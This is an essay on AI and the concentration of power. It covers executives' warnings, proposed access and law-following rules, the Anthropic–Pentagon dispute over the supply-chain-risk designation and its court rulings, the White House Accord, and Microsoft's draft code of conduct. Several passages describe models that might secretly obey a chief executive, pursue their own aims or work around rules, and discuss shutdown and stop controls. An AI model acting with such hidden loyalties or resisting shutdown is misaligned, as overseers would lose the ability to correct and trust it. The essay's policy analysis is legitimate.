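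In September, Altman said AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of AI, or if one person, company or country gained enormous power through it. According to *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), avoiding both would require a "narrow middle path". *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal safety framework.

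The January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had already ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk for abuse of power after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the reasons: the companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and could "brainwash" their users, who in some cases number in the hundreds of millions. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

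In June, Amodei wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and compared the danger from companies to the danger the East India Company posed. He presented Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check. Anthropic designed that check for itself, so it is a poor substitute for one that outsiders can enforce.

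Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. Altman's warning about liberty suits a company that would prefer fewer restrictions, while Amodei's rules could favour a company that can afford to comply with them. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, and Anthropic has released none. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release more open-weight models so that they do not lose customers to Chinese ones. Nvidia would also gain because everyone who runs a model needs chips.

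Amodei's warning about AI companies is more credible than most because it invites scrutiny of his own company, Anthropic. But warning about concentrated power is easier than giving up control, so the rules executives will accept are better evidence of their intentions.

### Sharing access and training AI to obey the law

Cotra proposes two rules that could help even if one company pulled far ahead. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A third party would have to check compliance with both rules.

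Requiring AI companies to sell access to their internal models would weaken exclusive access, because competitors, auditors and officials could buy the same advice the chief executive gets. But the rule would also need to cover price and capacity, because a company could otherwise charge an absurdly high price or sell very little. If a company could run ten million copies and sold access to only one million, its leaders would still control nine times as many copies as all its customers combined.

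The greater difficulty is that outsiders could misuse the models. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods they used to find weaknesses in encryption, but if they had to sell the models to everyone, criminals could use them to search for the same weaknesses. As a compromise, a developer could give its most dangerous models to the legislature, the courts, rival developers and security researchers, but not to the public. This builds on Forethought's advice to share access among several independent groups.

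Somebody would have to choose those groups, and a hostile government would exclude its opponents. To make this harder, Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government have a legal right to AI at least as capable as the government was allowed to use in that action. An opposition party under investigation could then defend itself with equally good advice, as long as the courts enforced the right.

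Law-following AI would help against criminals and against a chief executive who planned to seize power illegally. It would protect people much less from a government that could change the law or exploit gaps in it. For example, Amodei points out that the government can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. An AI system could use this data to build a detailed profile of every citizen without breaking the law.

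Buying AI from several suppliers, as Forethought advises, protects the state from any one of them. But it also makes it easier for the state to replace a supplier that refuses a request, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

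In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

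Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who had the authority to rule them out.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security.

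Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

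Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that define the term differently. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

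On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

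On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The court reasoned that although Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered, it shaped the behaviour of every new version through training, and the Pentagon could not rely on old versions forever.

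Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law applied only to subversion or deceit, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

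The September ruling leaves the second designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also creates uncertainty for other contractors.

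As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic's models.

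The Pentagon has a good argument in principle. Nobody elected Amodei, and an executive who could change military AI whenever they disapproved of an operation would have dangerous power over the state. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. A government can respond to an open refusal by buying elsewhere, but it may never learn of a secret loyalty.

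The dispute is also evidence that one supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government with other suppliers. Anthropic's limits could have bound the military only if its competitors had insisted on them too, and the penalty gave those competitors a reason not to. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June went further by barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that troops depend on. This helps protect the army from a company executive who wants to sabotage it, but it also stops a supplier from intervening if a president turns the army against the public.

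An act of Congress would be a better way to set these limits than a company's contract or a president's memo. If Congress banned a use, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, whichever company supplied the model. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, restricting the government's use of purchased data, and giving a court or legal review panel an off-switch for autonomous weapons. European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European developer that objected to a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

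### The White House Accord and other proposed rules

So far, the administration has preferred voluntary promises to new laws. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Görgen describes it as "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force. It encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by its AI, and hire an outside auditor who reports to its board. No public authority can punish a company that ignores the auditor's findings. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement but did not say what they would be.

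In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. Because the agreement is voluntary, missing either deadline would not in itself break the law.

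The audits could still expose a chief executive who had evaded the company's controls, if the board was willing to act. That is doubtful where the chief executive controls the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta through a majority of the shareholder votes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning an industry body to write standards, including rules for reporting incidents. Görgen reports that they intend to launch it by early 2027, and that Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without the government. Common standards would help auditors compare companies, but the largest developers would write the rules for themselves and perhaps for their smaller competitors.

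On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

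Requiring a court's approval would make it harder for a president to block a model as punishment for its developer's politics. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic has reason to want that protection. But waiting until a catastrophe is imminent could leave too little time to act, and evaluators without licences might compete for business by being lenient. The bill also seems weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which models would be tested by either a government agency or organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A better compromise might let regulators suspend a model for a few weeks on weaker evidence, then require a court to approve any longer ban.

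Microsoft proposes building human control into the models themselves. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the September draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

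In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. He wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). This would help if a model pursued its own aims or secretly obeyed someone else. But if the authorised person is planning a coup, a model that puts human control first could help them carry it out, unless its rules also specify whose orders to refuse.
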